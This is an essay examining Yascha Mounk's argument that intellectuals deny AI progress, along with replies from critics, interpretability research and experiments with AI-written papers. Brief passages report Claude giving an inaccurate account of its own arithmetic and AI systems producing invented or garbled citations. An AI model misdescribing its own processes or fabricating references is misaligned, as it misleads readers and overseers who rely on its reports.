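# Yascha Mounk's argument that intellectuals underestimate AI progress

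## Mounk's argument and why he thinks people deny AI progress

Yascha Mounk is a political scientist and writer. He grew up in Germany, studied at Cambridge and Harvard, teaches international affairs at Johns Hopkins University, and founded the magazine Persuasion in 2020. He has written five books, including *The People versus Democracy* and *The Identity Trap*, and is best known as a critic of right-wing populism and left-wing identity politics. In several essays between January 2025 and February 2026, he argued that many educated people, especially academics, journalists and humanists, refuse to see how capable artificial intelligence (AI) has become, largely because they find the truth painful.

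Mounk's argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Developers train an LLM on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. LLMs sometimes present an invented quotation, source or fact as real, an error known as a hallucination. Critics often call LLMs "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors introduced the phrase in 2021 for the view that an LLM recombines patterns of words by probability without understanding them. People who call LLMs "autocomplete" are making the same criticism in everyday language.

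### From "all hype" to "deep denial"

Mounk's *15 Observations About Artificial Intelligence* appeared at the end of January 2025, days after the Chinese model DeepSeek caused American technology stocks to fall. He reported that many of his friends still thought AI was "all hype". People claimed in viral posts that progress had stalled, or that the programs were useful only for plagiarizing school assignments. Mounk called all of this "cope", slang for a belief that people hold because it comforts them. As evidence, he described everyday tasks he had used AI for within a few weeks, including practicing spoken Chinese, translating his articles into French and German, learning poker, planning a meal from leftovers and finding the footnote in which John Rawls discusses abortion. He granted that human experts with enough time and money could have done most of these things as well or slightly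 better, but said that no human assistant does all of them instantly and for almost nothing.

Mounk conceded much of the claim that progress had slowed, agreeing that over the previous year models had gained less from extra data and computing power than optimists expected. But he doubted that this meant progress had stopped, partly because of the improvement he saw as a teacher. The first public version of ChatGPT, he thought, could have earned a student a B or B+ for an essay in the humanities or social sciences, while the models of early 2025 could earn an A- or an A, partly thanks to grade inflation. He also expected AI companies to find new methods once the old ones stopped producing gains. He offered this as a layman's opinion.

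The January essay also contains a short passage on human self-regard, which Mounk expanded in *The Third Humbling of Humanity* (April 2025). He started from Sigmund Freud's remark that science had dealt two great blows to humanity's "naive self-love": Copernicus showed that the universe does not revolve around the earth, and Darwin showed that humans descend from other animals. Freud proposed his own theory of the unconscious as a third blow, which Mounk dismisses as self-promotion for ideas that later research discredited. Mounk proposes AI instead, because machines may soon do better than people at writing poems, composing songs and making films, which people have long regarded as the most human activities. A poll in which readers preferred an AI translation of Homer, and a study in which they preferred AI poems, persuaded him that this would happen soon.

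Mounk wrote in April 2025 that the third humbling was near but "yet to materialize". He thought that poetry matters to readers partly because another person felt what it expresses, and that AI models seem to lack such feelings. Readers might therefore always prefer work they believe to be human. He was less sure that poets and novelists would stay motivated once a machine could do the job faster and better.

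The essay that drew the most argument came at the end of July 2025. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, compared the arrival of AI to the Industrial Revolution and called the comparison conservative. Commentators who treated AI as one interesting topic among many reminded him of an observer in early nineteenth-century Manchester who studied molehills and missed the mountain. He allowed that The New York Times and NPR publish some smart assessments. Too much of the coverage in such places, however, fell under what he named "AI denialism", and he sorted it into three genres:

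- **AI is incompetent.** Articles of this kind portray chatbots as forever prone to hallucination and unable to manage basic tasks. Mounk calls this the purest form of denialism because anyone who uses the programs can see that it is false. He does admit one lasting weakness: a chatbot that cannot find a half-remembered quotation tends to make one up.
- **AI is a stochastic parrot.** Here Mounk accepts the description of the mechanism, prediction from patterns in data, and denies that it shows anything about what the programs can do.
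- **AI will not matter much to the economy.** Mounk accepts that neither mass disruption of office work nor the promised productivity gains had arrived by mid-2025. He blames the slowness with which firms and protected professions reorganize themselves.

Calling all three claims "denial" hides how different they are. The claim that chatbots cannot do basic tasks is factual, and a morning with a chatbot can refute it. The parrot claim is mostly about what words like "understand" mean and how much a system's inner workings matter. The economic claim is a forecast, and on Mounk's own account, economists who said in July 2025 that AI had so far changed little were describing the record correctly. "Denial" is a poor word for making a different forecast, though it fits someone who rejects an obvious fact. Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026), which discusses another writer's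 use of the label, objects that calling someone a denialist is a way to avoid answering them. That objection goes too far against Mounk, who spends most of the July essay answering the arguments one by one, but his use of the word does assume from the start that the other side's trouble is psychological.

Mounk admits at the end of the same essay that he had become convinced AI was "if anything, underhyped", yet found it hard to act on that conviction. He was not a programmer, so he had little useful to say about the technology, and he lacked the industry contacts to know whom to ask. Most articles in Persuasion did not discuss AI, and those that did often had few readers. His behavior is a small piece of evidence about the people he criticizes, because it shows that habit and lack of expertise can lead a person to ignore AI in practice without denying anything about it.

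Over the following months, Mounk interviewed the computer scientist David Bau about how LLMs work, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about their risks, and Nate Soares, who argues that AI could kill everyone. His November 2025 essay, *Colleges Are Surrendering to AI*, discussed how colleges should respond. In *The Humanities Are About to Be Automated*, published in Persuasion in February 2026, he reported that many people he knew, especially in the humanities, were still in "deep denial". To prove them wrong, he had the model Claude write a paper in his own field, political theory, in under two hours, and judged that a serious journal would accept it after minor revisions.

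By December 2026, Mounk was hearing a different reason for dismissing AI progress. In his podcast episode *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem*, he remarked that people outside the field often bring up AI's water use before anything else. Some feel guilty about using a chatbot, and others conclude that AI cannot transform or threaten the world because the water and energy will run out first. Masley, an independent writer on AI and data centers, replied that a person would have to send about 200 to 1,000 chatbot prompts a day to raise their own carbon emissions by one percent. His reply addresses the guilt better than the prediction about resources, which depends on the growth of the whole industry.

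### Jia Tolentino, the one critic he names

Mounk names very few of the intellectuals who he says deny AI progress. In the four essays, he refers to them as "many of my friends", "many people I know" and "some distinguished economists". The exception is Jia Tolentino, a staff writer at The New Yorker, whose 2025 essay *My Brain Finally Broke* Mounk presents as an extreme case of a common attitude. He quotes her calling AI "frankly gross" and admitting that she had never used ChatGPT. He compares her to a reactionary priest who denounces the railways and is proud never to have ridden on one.

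Tolentino's piece is a personal essay about losing her sense of what is real, and AI is only one of its subjects. In the lines that Mounk quotes, she objects that AI presents bias as neutrality, that it hallucinates, and that people who use ChatGPT more become lonelier and more dependent on it. Only the remark about hallucination fits any of his three genres. She does not claim there that the models have stopped improving or that they won't affect the economy, and her worry about dependence makes sense only if chatbots work well enough for people to rely on them. Freddie deBoer, an essayist who took her side, summed up her position as dislike, saying that she does not find LLMs useful, does not trust their social effects, and so does not use them.

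Mounk's best point against her is her admission that she has never used ChatGPT. She knows what it can do only from other people's accounts, which soon become outdated because the product changes quickly. That weakens anything she might say about its competence, but it does much less to weaken her complaint about loneliness, since a person can judge what casinos do to gamblers without placing a bet. She is a good example of someone who dislikes AI but a poor example of someone who believes it is incompetent or unimportant.

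In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2026), Rutger Bregman, the Dutch historian who wrote *Utopia for Realists*, names more of the people he criticizes. He points to Noam Chomsky, who called such systems a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" in a March 2023 New York Times essay, and to Bender and Gebru. All three are prominent and have put their arguments in writing. Bregman says they believed the AI project would soon "hit a wall", and that this belief has collapsed. But the statements he cites from them contain no such forecast. Chomsky said that the systems cannot really think, and a person can hold that view while expecting them to become very powerful.

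### Threatened work and wounded pride

Mounk sets out most of his theory of denial in the April essay. He writes that when machines make rapid progress in areas that feel intimate to people, some will grab at any explanation of why the results are not quite real. He calls the usual arguments attempts at "self-soothing" and places them in the tradition of the priests and moralists who would not accept that humans descended from apes.

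The comparison is imperfect because people who resisted Copernicus and Darwin were rejecting evidence about how things already were, whereas the third humbling was something Mounk still expected in April 2025. A reader could have had ordinary reasons to doubt the prediction that AI would soon write better poems than the best human poets. Many people have also taken offense at theories that turned out to be false, so injured pride is little evidence of whether someone's judgment is right or wrong.

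His complaint about definitions is stronger because it concerns the argument rather than the person making it. "Intelligence" has no fixed meaning, and if someone decides that nothing built from algorithms can qualify, no evidence can count against their claim that AI is not intelligent. In the February 2026 essay, the humanists change their position whenever Mounk presses them to define intelligence or creativity. When they do commit to a definition, he says, they argue in a circle: only works by humans count as creative, an LLM is not human, so its works are not creative. The argument is valid, but its first premise already rules out creative work by anything nonhuman, so no poem or proof by an LLM could change the conclusion.

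Some people surely do argue in this circular way. But a similar view, that creative work requires an experience to express or something the maker wants to tell another person, is not circular. The question is then whether an LLM has either, and the answer could in principle be yes or no. Mounk himself says something similar when he writes that AI models seem to lack the emotions that make poetry matter to readers. A humanist who denies that LLMs are creative may mean only that, and may agree with Mounk about everything LLMs can do.

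Mounk also invokes motivated reasoning, the habit of reasoning toward a conclusion one already wants. In February 2026, he predicted that many people would call Claude's paper deeply flawed or stupid, and he attributed that reaction to motivated reasoning in advance. Some people no doubt would say so to protect themselves, but his prediction makes a reviewer who finds a real flaw look the same as one in denial. To his credit, Mounk suggested a way to check, inviting doubtful colleagues to try getting such a paper into a journal.

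*Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments* (2026) gives a fuller account of why intellectuals deny AI progress. The essay is by Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, four members of a philosophy and psychology lab at Boston University, including the philosopher Joshua May. One reason they give is that AI disrupts intellectuals' work. Professors have to read machine-written term papers and redesign their courses. Freelance writers lose commissions for marketing copy, editors are overwhelmed by machine-made submissions, and illustrators lose book covers to image generators. They also argue that cultural elites have held a near-monopoly on certain mental skills, and that if AI makes those skills widely available, the people who built an identity on them lose status. The last reason they give is anger at technology executives who sided with Donald Trump.

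People in this position want reasons to condemn AI. To explain where they find them, Kumar and colleagues borrow the philosopher Dan Williams's idea of a "marketplace of rationalizations", in which writers earn attention by supplying arguments that their audience would like to be true. These arguments can be accurate but one-sided, as when a critic discusses the disinformation that LLMs produce without asking whether they are more reliable than the sources they replace. Opposition to AI then becomes a sign of moral seriousness and spreads to colleagues whose own work isn't threatened. The essay adds that following the opinion of one's peers is often rational. It also quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom, who likened asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber.

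This improves on Mounk's version because it makes a prediction. If people deny AI progress because it threatens their status, then people whose work AI threatens should be more dismissive than people who know the technology equally well but whose work is safe. Neither Mounk nor the Boston group reports a survey that tests this. Mounk himself doesn't fit the theory well. He is a writer and professor who wrote in January 2025 that better models would mean an existential crisis for writers like him, yet he concluded that AI was underhyped.

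Bregman writes that climate denial was a problem of the right twenty years ago and that AI denial is now a problem of the left. He sees a series of retreats in both. Climate deniers first said that the planet was not warming, then that humans were not the cause, then that the damage would be mild, then that fixing it cost too much. AI skeptics first said that LLMs were autocomplete, then that they could imitate but never reason, then that no serious business used them, then that the whole industry was a bubble.

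The analogy fits anyone who said LLMs would never do some particular thing, saw them do it, and immediately made the same claim about something else. Bregman does not show that any one person made the whole series of moves. A series assembled from different people's claims shows only that AI has many critics with different objections, some of which have failed. Reasonable people also change their claims after losing an argument. The climate deniers of 2006 were contradicted by a long record of measurements, whereas much of the dispute over AI is about the next ten years.

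### deBoer turns the diagnosis around

Within months of the July essay, deBoer replied in *The Rage of the AI Guy* (2025) that Mounk's description does not fit the skeptics. He says almost nobody claims that LLMs are totally incompetent. In his account, LLMs can do impressive tricks, but these fall short of what the companies promise and go wrong too unpredictably for serious work.

DeBoer also thinks Mounk is wrong about which view dominates the press. He argues that news coverage already favors what he calls the maximalist position, that AI will bring utopia or extinction. He cites a special AI issue of The New York Times Magazine without, he says, one line of real skepticism, and popular podcasters who had interviewed only believers. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, makes a similar complaint a year later. She writes that mainstream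 discussion treats it as settled that AI is the most transformative technology of all time, and passes over the stranger beliefs from which that conclusion grew. She notes that a lot of money now depends on this conclusion, since the coming of superhuman AI was a large part of SpaceX's pitch to investors in June 2026. Mounk also complained about "hypemen" on social media in the same July essay. He and deBoer disagree about the balance in serious newspapers and magazines, and neither counted articles.

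deBoer's larger charge is that the believers are the emotional ones. He traces the excitement about AI to two sources. One is a deep dissatisfaction with modern life. The other is the tendency of every conscious creature to feel that it lives at a special time. Put together, they produce a longing for a great break in history that will lift the burden of commuting, debt, illness and finally death. Humans have felt this longing before, and deBoer goes through a list: the Jacobins and their republic of virtue, the Xhosa who slaughtered their cattle on a girl's prophecy and starved, the scientists who expected the Human Genome Project to remake medicine. Mounk had compared skeptics to priests who rejected Darwin, and deBoer in turn places Mounk among the prophets of the end times.

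deBoer's second source is chronocentrism, the usually mistaken belief that one's own era is uniquely important. Mounk had used the term before deBoer did. In January 2025, he called chronocentrism a temptation that people throughout history have failed to resist, and said that predictions of AI ending humanity might well be another example, though he would not rule them out. In July he wrote that history would divide into a pre-AI and a post-AI era and did not repeat the warning, so deBoer's criticism is fair to that essay but not to the series as a whole.

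The longing for deliverance doesn't explain Mounk's view well. He expects AI to severely damage human self-esteem, thinks it could make many people poor, and said that Claude's paper left him both elated and depressed. deBoer has a better argument that doesn't rely on psychology. Most people who predicted a total break with the past were wrong, so anyone who hears a new prediction of that kind should start out doubtful. That is a sound starting point, but it can't settle the question, because some breaks did happen. deBoer himself names several, including the car and electric light, and says he will believe in this one when somebody shows him the changes.

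Evidence should settle the dispute, because people's motives don't show whether their claims are true. Although Kumar and colleagues write about the critics' motives, they say that rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A translator who fears for her income may be right that machine translation misses the tone of a novel, since she is also the person best able to hear it. The head of an AI company may likewise profit from predicting rapid progress and still be right. Motives do matter when a listener can't check a claim and has to decide how far to trust the speaker. In this dispute, that is a reason to be cautious about both professors, who have standing to protect, and executives, who have shares to sell.

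A more mundane explanation for the skeptics' mistakes is that many have not used a recent model. All the writers who accuse them of denial mention this in passing. Mounk says that anyone who bothered to try the programs would know better, Bregman imagines people who tried ChatGPT in 2023, saw it fail at a limerick and closed the tab, and the Boston group thinks that many critics know only models several years out of date. Such people are misinformed rather than in denial, and an afternoon with a current model would correct much of what they get wrong.

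## The autocomplete objection and Mounk's political theory experiment

In a 2020 paper with the computational linguist Alexander Koller, Bender made the most careful case that LLMs don't understand language. The paper came out a year before the parrot paper and more than two years before ChatGPT.

### The octopus and the parrot

Bender (2026) revisits the argument in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, a lecture to humanities scholars. Language is a system of signs, each of which pairs a form (sounds or written marks) with a meaning. A language model learns by predicting strings of text, so it receives only form.

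Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is superb at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in the second islander's place. While the talk is routine, the first islander notices nothing. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

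On this account, meaning links words to something outside language, including what a speaker wants to get across. In an everyday example from Bender's lecture, a woman wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining, and her friend says yes. She concludes that he thinks she should take the umbrella, but he can fairly answer that he never said so. The word "yes" does not contain his intention, so she had to work it out by thinking about him.

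Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got nonsense. A current chatbot gives sensible advice, but this is weak evidence against their argument because the chatbot has read a great deal about bears and the octopus had read nothing about them. Today's LLMs also receive more than form, which is a bigger problem for the argument. Many learn from images as well as text, and developers reward them when the code they write runs or their answer to a math problem is correct. Bender and Koller acknowledged in 2020 that a learner given computer code together with tests of what the code should do has partial "grounding", a link between the form and what it is about. Applied to the models of 2026, the octopus argument shows at most that the first stage of training cannot supply meaning by itself.

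deBoer argues from the machinery instead. He says Mounk tries to refute an account of how LLMs work by pointing to their results. For deBoer, the parrot description stays true whatever the programs produce, because they take in a string of text and return the string that their training makes likely. He sees no thinking in this and "no mental space in which reasoning could occur". He adds that if the models only mimic, it becomes hard to interpret their output or hold anyone accountable for it.

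deBoer doesn't keep to this position. Soon after saying that it doesn't matter what LLMs can do, he offers ChatGPT's defeat by an old chess program as a sign that it cannot reason. If a lost game counts as evidence against reasoning, then a won game or a new mathematical proof has to count as evidence for it. He also points out that LLMs, when asked, usually say that they can't reason. But if they only mimic text, that answer is mimicry too, and it reveals nothing about how they work.

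"Prediction" also describes less than he assumes. It refers to the task developers set during training, not to how the network performs it. A program that has to predict what follows "36 + 59 =" could have memorized the answer or could calculate it by adding the numbers.

### Mounk's three replies

In April 2025, Mounk answered that the parrot objection confuses how a system functions with what it can do. He argued that nobody denies Shakespeare's intelligence just because neurons exchanging electrochemical signals produced the sonnets. In July, he added that if chatbots finish almost instantly what took skilled people weeks, they will transform the world regardless of how they do it.

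This is right as a claim about effects. A company can replace its translators with software that doesn't understand French. But Bender could accept the whole argument and still deny that LLMs understand anything. The Shakespeare comparison shows that a physical description of a mechanism doesn't rule out intelligence, but it doesn't show that the mechanism has any. Nobody thinks a recording of *Hamlet* is intelligent, though it also produces Shakespeare's words by a physical process.

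Mounk would need something like functionalism to infer understanding from performance. Functionalism is the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, regardless of what it is made of. If an LLM had states that played all the roles of understanding, a functionalist would say that it understands. About a third of the philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey favored functionalism about consciousness, more than favored any rival, so a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) exaggerates when it says that functionalism was "a dead letter" until philosophers became starstruck by AI. But most of those surveyed did not favor it, and Mounk gives no argument for it.

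How a system works also affects how it will handle new cases. A student who memorized last year's answers and a student who learned the method get the same grade until the teacher changes the questions. Anyone deciding whether to trust an LLM with an unfamiliar case therefore has reason to care whether it has memorized answers or learned a method.

Mounk's second reply is that human minds may be pattern-matchers too. Bender objects to the comparison itself. She quotes two critics of the brain-as-computer metaphor, Alexis Baria and Keith Cross, who say it grants the human mind "less complexity than is owed". She also points out that children learn language among people who talk with them about a shared situation. An LLM, by contrast, trains on far more words than any child hears. Mounk weakens his own case by saying that scientists are about as far from understanding the mind as they are from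 understanding ChatGPT. If so, nobody can say how alike the two are. His reply still supports a smaller but useful point, that "it only matches patterns" is no objection until somebody shows that human thought relies on something else.

His third reply, that skeptics define intelligence so that only humans can have it, does not apply to Bender and Koller. They stipulate that their learner, an octopus, is extremely intelligent. They deny that even a brilliant mind could learn meaning from form alone, and they would say the same of a human who had access only to the cable.

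Some scholars reject the idea that an LLM must be either a mind or a parrot. Underwood, a literary scholar who works with computational methods, writes that AI progressed quickly over the past decade because models learned to imitate vast and diverse collections of text and images. Some frustrated researchers dismissed the results as parrots. He contrasts them with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and others, who have compared LLMs to writing, print and libraries, which also let people draw on what others have worked out. Their view explains why a system built on imitation can be so useful, but it explains less well how LLMs can prove theorems no human had proved.

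### Kasparov, Deep Blue and the Atari

Mounk supports the pattern-matching reply with a story about chess. In 1997, Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue, and one move shook him. He had expected the machine to take a tactical advantage that he sensed would weaken its position, but it didn't. Deep Blue had used brute calculation to reach a judgment that Kasparov made by intuition. Mounk says LLMs draw on past games to predict which move feels right, so they play more like Kasparov than Deep Blue did. He adds that today's chatbots "vastly outperform" Deep Blue.

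General-purpose LLMs were still weak at chess in mid-2025. In June, a month before Mounk's essay, an engineer named Robert Caruso had ChatGPT play *Video Chess*, a 1979 cartridge for the Atari 2600 console, on its beginner level. ChatGPT mixed up rooks and bishops, lost track of its pieces and lost the game. DeBoer mentions this defeat. In August, Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for general-purpose LLMs, and some games ended because a model kept proposing illegal moves. OpenAI's o3 won the tournament. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, guessed that it played at about a 1200 rating, roughly the level of a casual club player.

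The principle behind the analogy holds up better than the facts. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of network that LLMs use, on ten million games in which a strong chess engine had evaluated the positions. Without searching ahead, it reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people. Trained pattern recognition can therefore play superb chess, and deBoer was wrong to treat one chatbot's defeat as a sign of what all such systems must lack. But Kasparov also calculated many moves ahead and kept track of where his pieces were.

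### What researchers find inside the models

Researchers can now check some claims about what happens inside an LLM. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They searched the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, then altered the features to see how the output changed.

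In one test of rhyme, the researchers gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it" and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active just before it began the second line. Without intervention, the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The model had selected the last word in advance and written the line to reach it, even though it still produced one word at a time.

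In another test, Claude added 36 and 59 using two parallel processes, one estimating the sum and the other working out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one. Claude did compute the sum, but its explanation parroted what people write about addition. That is a good reason to ignore what LLMs say about their own reasoning, including the denials that deBoer cites.

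Skeptics can point out that Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has discussed the possibility that LLMs run on a "bag of heuristics", many narrow tricks in place of a coherent model of the world, and the method for adding 36 and 59 looks a lot like two such tricks. Bender can say that choosing "rabbit" because it rhymes with "grab it" requires only the word's form and no connection to actual rabbits. But deBoer's statement that there is no space for reasoning is a factual claim about how LLMs work internally, and the evidence is against it. The experiments are much weaker evidence against Bender's claim about meaning, because they don't show whether any of the features connects to the world in the way she requires.

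### A political theory paper in two hours

In February 2026, Mounk set the definitions aside and ran a test. He wrote in Persuasion that he counts the ability to make a "novel, interesting, and plausible argument about politics" as one important sign of intelligence, and that he had spent most of a decade acquiring it. He asked Claude Opus 4.6, then a leading model, to write a political theory paper that a top journal could publish.

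Claude looked at recent publications and proposed five ideas. Mounk picked one, uploaded two recent papers from the journal *Political Theory*, and asked for an outline that followed the field's conventions. They then went section by section, and Mounk gave one round of general comments on each. He complained, for instance, that the section on John Stuart Mill repeated the familiar defense of free speech in *On Liberty*, and told Claude to quote more obscure texts such as Mill's letters. Mounk spent most of the two hours reading Claude's text.

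The paper argues that Google, Meta and OpenAI hold a kind of power that theorists have missed. It calls this power "epistemic domination" and defines it as an unaccountable ability to shape the information, framings and questions from which a whole political community forms its beliefs. It claims that Mill and Alexis de Tocqueville feared this power in the nineteenth century but had no name for it, and that citizens cannot govern themselves unless they are free of it.

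Mounk found the result "depressingly good". He thought it was not very original, but said he would have respected a fellow graduate student more for presenting it. He did not submit it to a journal, because the ethics of submitting under false pretenses are disputed. He left most of the references unchecked so that readers would see the text as Claude wrote it, and expected some mistakes.

Claude's notes contain several mistakes that a careful editor could fix in an afternoon. Claude garbled the details of two real essays about epistemic domination, which one commenter reported did not exist. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists one of them under Keith Raymond Harris in the third issue of volume 11 of the journal *Thought*. Claude credits it to "Kiefer Roberts Harris" and gives the wrong issue and pages. The other, *The Time of Epistemic Domination* (2022), came out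 in April 2022, but Claude dates it to 2021. Another note changes the first name of Venkatesh Vaditya, who wrote *Social Imaginary and Epistemic Discrimination* (2020), to "Vrinda". The first note contains an unfilled placeholder, and the last mentions a companion article "currently in preparation".

Harris's essay causes a more serious problem. *Epistemic Domination* (Harris, 2022) defines the term as one party's capacity to control the evidence available to another who cannot do the same in return. Harris's *On Epistemic Domination* (2025), published on the Blog of the APA two months before Mounk's experiment, explains that the capacity is enough, whether or not anyone uses it, and applies the idea to authoritarian states and prominent media figures. Claude's paper also stresses capacity over use, but it presents the concept as a new adaptation of a postcolonial term and classes Harris's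 work as feminist epistemology in a footnote. The two concepts differ, since Claude's covers framings and questions as well as evidence, and requires that the power be unaccountable. But a referee who knew Harris's essay would want the paper to explain the difference, which would weaken its claim to originality, so "minor revisions" looks optimistic.

Another objection, raised by some readers, was that Mounk had really written the paper himself, with a very fast assistant. He knew which of the five ideas was promising, which journal to imitate, and that political theorists would be bored by another summary of *On Liberty*. Mounk admits that his feedback drew on his training but calls it very minimal, and he thinks that someone with basic knowledge of the field could do the same. A single trial guided by an expert can't show whether he is right. A novice could repeat the experiment to test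 this, or Claude could be left to choose among its own ideas.

Mounk was also the only judge, and he knew who the author was. He had chosen the idea and asked for the changes, so the paper was bound to suit his taste better than a stranger's.

A further objection is that much of the humanities depends on material that is not in any model's training data, such as uncatalogued manuscripts. Mounk concedes that political theory may be an easy case, because it needs no new data and its classic texts are probably well represented in the training data. Yet his conclusion also covers art history, theology and comparative literature. Bender's lecture quotes two art historians, Sonja Drimmer and Christopher Nygren, who wrote in 2025 that the only benefit of AI in their field so far had been to show how poorly equipped it is for historical research. They were judging older models, but Mounk's experiment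 provides no evidence against their claim.

### AI-written papers in front of reviewers

Other people have submitted AI-written work to reviewers, mostly in computer science. The best-known case is the AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that the system's developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. The reviewers knew that some submissions were written by AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two scored below it.

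The workshop's standard for acceptance was low. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, the information scientist Jodi Schneider notes that the workshop accepted 70 percent of papers, and says that a mediocre graduate student could get one in three papers into such a venue. Jeff Clune, one of the developers, calls the papers "okay but not great" and admits to invented references and duplicated figures. He also says that a paper costs about $140 and takes 15 hours to produce.

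Newer systems have not clearly done better. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an automated reviewer favored accepting 41 percent of papers by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 52 percent of human papers that a top conference had rejected and 76 percent of those it had accepted. Human reviewers may be stricter. In *MLReplicate* (2026), experienced researchers reviewed ten AI-generated papers that had already passed an automated review and were markedly more critical than that review had been.

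Evidence from outside computer science is mixed. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined 6,957 submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal they help to edit. Submissions had risen 42 percent since ChatGPT appeared, AI-generated writing accounted for nearly all of the increase, and the editors rejected almost all of the AI-driven work. Their software detects machine-written prose, mainly in abstracts, but cannot identify who had the ideas. Authors who have a chatbot write for them may also be careless in other ways, so the rejections are weak evidence of what an expert could produce with a good model.

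Law professors were far more impressed. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment in which sixteen American professors wrote questions about contract law, answered them, and then compared human and AI answers without knowing which was which. Across 2,918 comparisons, they preferred the AI's answer about 75 percent of the time. Contract law calls for judgment, so the result does support Mounk's argument. However, the answers were short explanations for students, whereas a research paper has to sustain an argument and add something new.

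Philosophy will soon have a test closer to Mounk's. The *AI Philosophy Competition*, run by the philosophers Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, invited essays written mainly by AI, due by October 31, 2026. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and the results are due at the end of January. Entrants had to report how they produced each essay, which should help show how much depends on the person guiding the AI. But the judges will know that AI wrote the essays, so the competition can't show whether such work would pass as human.

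### What the humanities are for

Mounk thinks the humanities will matter more than ever, because people will need help deciding how to live in a world that needs them less. But he says professors at top universities put their effort into niche articles that a handful of colleagues will read, leaving less for teaching and mentoring. He considers this absurd already, and "totally indefensible" once a machine can write the articles. His argument doesn't depend on whether his particular paper would have been accepted.

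In Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a reason to keep machine-written papers out of journals even if some are good. He argues that readers have limited time and need some sign of what deserves it, which an expert provides by struggling to find the right words but not by merely approving an LLM's draft. This argument works well for unsolicited manuscripts but less well for journals because, as the philosopher Dale Miller replied, publication in a leading journal is already strong evidence that a paper is worth reading, whoever wrote it. Enforcement is also difficult. When an associate professor wrote to Daily Nous about refereeing a suspected case, the site advised collecting telltale passages for the editor and avoiding AI detectors, whose accuracy it considers questionable (*If You Think You're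 Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, 2026).

Eric Schliesser, a philosopher and political theorist, responded to Mounk on his blog, Digressions & Impressions, the day after the essay appeared. He treats the experiment as "a kind of existence proof" that LLMs can, or soon will be able to, write humanities articles with little guidance. That is generous, since no journal had accepted the paper. Schliesser focuses on the effect on academic careers. The top journals in his fields reject nearly everything, and universities use publication in them as a signal when they hire and promote. That signal stops working if anyone can produce such articles.

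Schliesser would be glad to see publishing separated from the contest for jobs, though he admits he would miss getting credit for his work. He suspects that some scholars are already turning to subjects where LLMs have little to imitate, such as ephemera and objects nobody has written about. He doubts that teaching and mentoring could replace publishing as the source of prestige, a shift that Mounk's argument might suggest. Prestige requires scarcity and a way to make fine distinctions between candidates, and he thinks teaching offers neither. He fears that some universities will drop the humanities if they find they don't need the prestige those fields bring.

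## How capable AI is and how fast it improves

Mounk's political theory paper tested one model on one task. In July 2025 he made the broader claim that AI rivals "all but the most gifted humans" in most fields. The evidence he gave that year was his experience as a teacher, a poll about Homer, a study of imitation poems and a list of things chatbots can do. Much of it is weak. Stronger evidence came later, mostly from mathematics, which he hardly discussed.

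### Grades, Homer and imitation Whitman

Mounk estimates that AI essays had risen from the B range to the A range by January 2025, but this is one teacher's impression, and he describes no blind grading. He also concedes that grades are inflated, which makes them a poor measure of progress. If most competent essays get at least an A-, a small improvement can lift an essay out of the Bs, and even a large improvement after that barely changes the grade. An experienced professor can still tell a better essay from a worse one, so the estimate is decent evidence that the models improved, but it doesn't reliably measure by how much.

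In the Homer poll, a classics enthusiast on X posted one passage of the *Odyssey* in four English versions, three by the translators Robert Fitzgerald, Richmond Lattimore and Emily Wilson and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o got more than twice as many votes as the runner-up. Mounk concluded that chatbots now beat the best human translators, at least by popular taste. But the voters were self-selected and judged a single passage. Those who couldn't read the Greek could judge how well the English read, but not how faithful it was to the original. The human translators also split the vote, so GPT-4o could have beaten each of them by two to one with about 41 percent of the total, even though most voters preferred a human version.

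The poetry study is better evidence, though it shows less than Mounk took from it. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh chose five lesser-known poems by each of ten poets, including Chaucer, Whitman and Plath. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five, whatever their quality. Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* reports that 1,634 participants each read five poems by one poet and five imitations, and guessed which were which. They were right about 46 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

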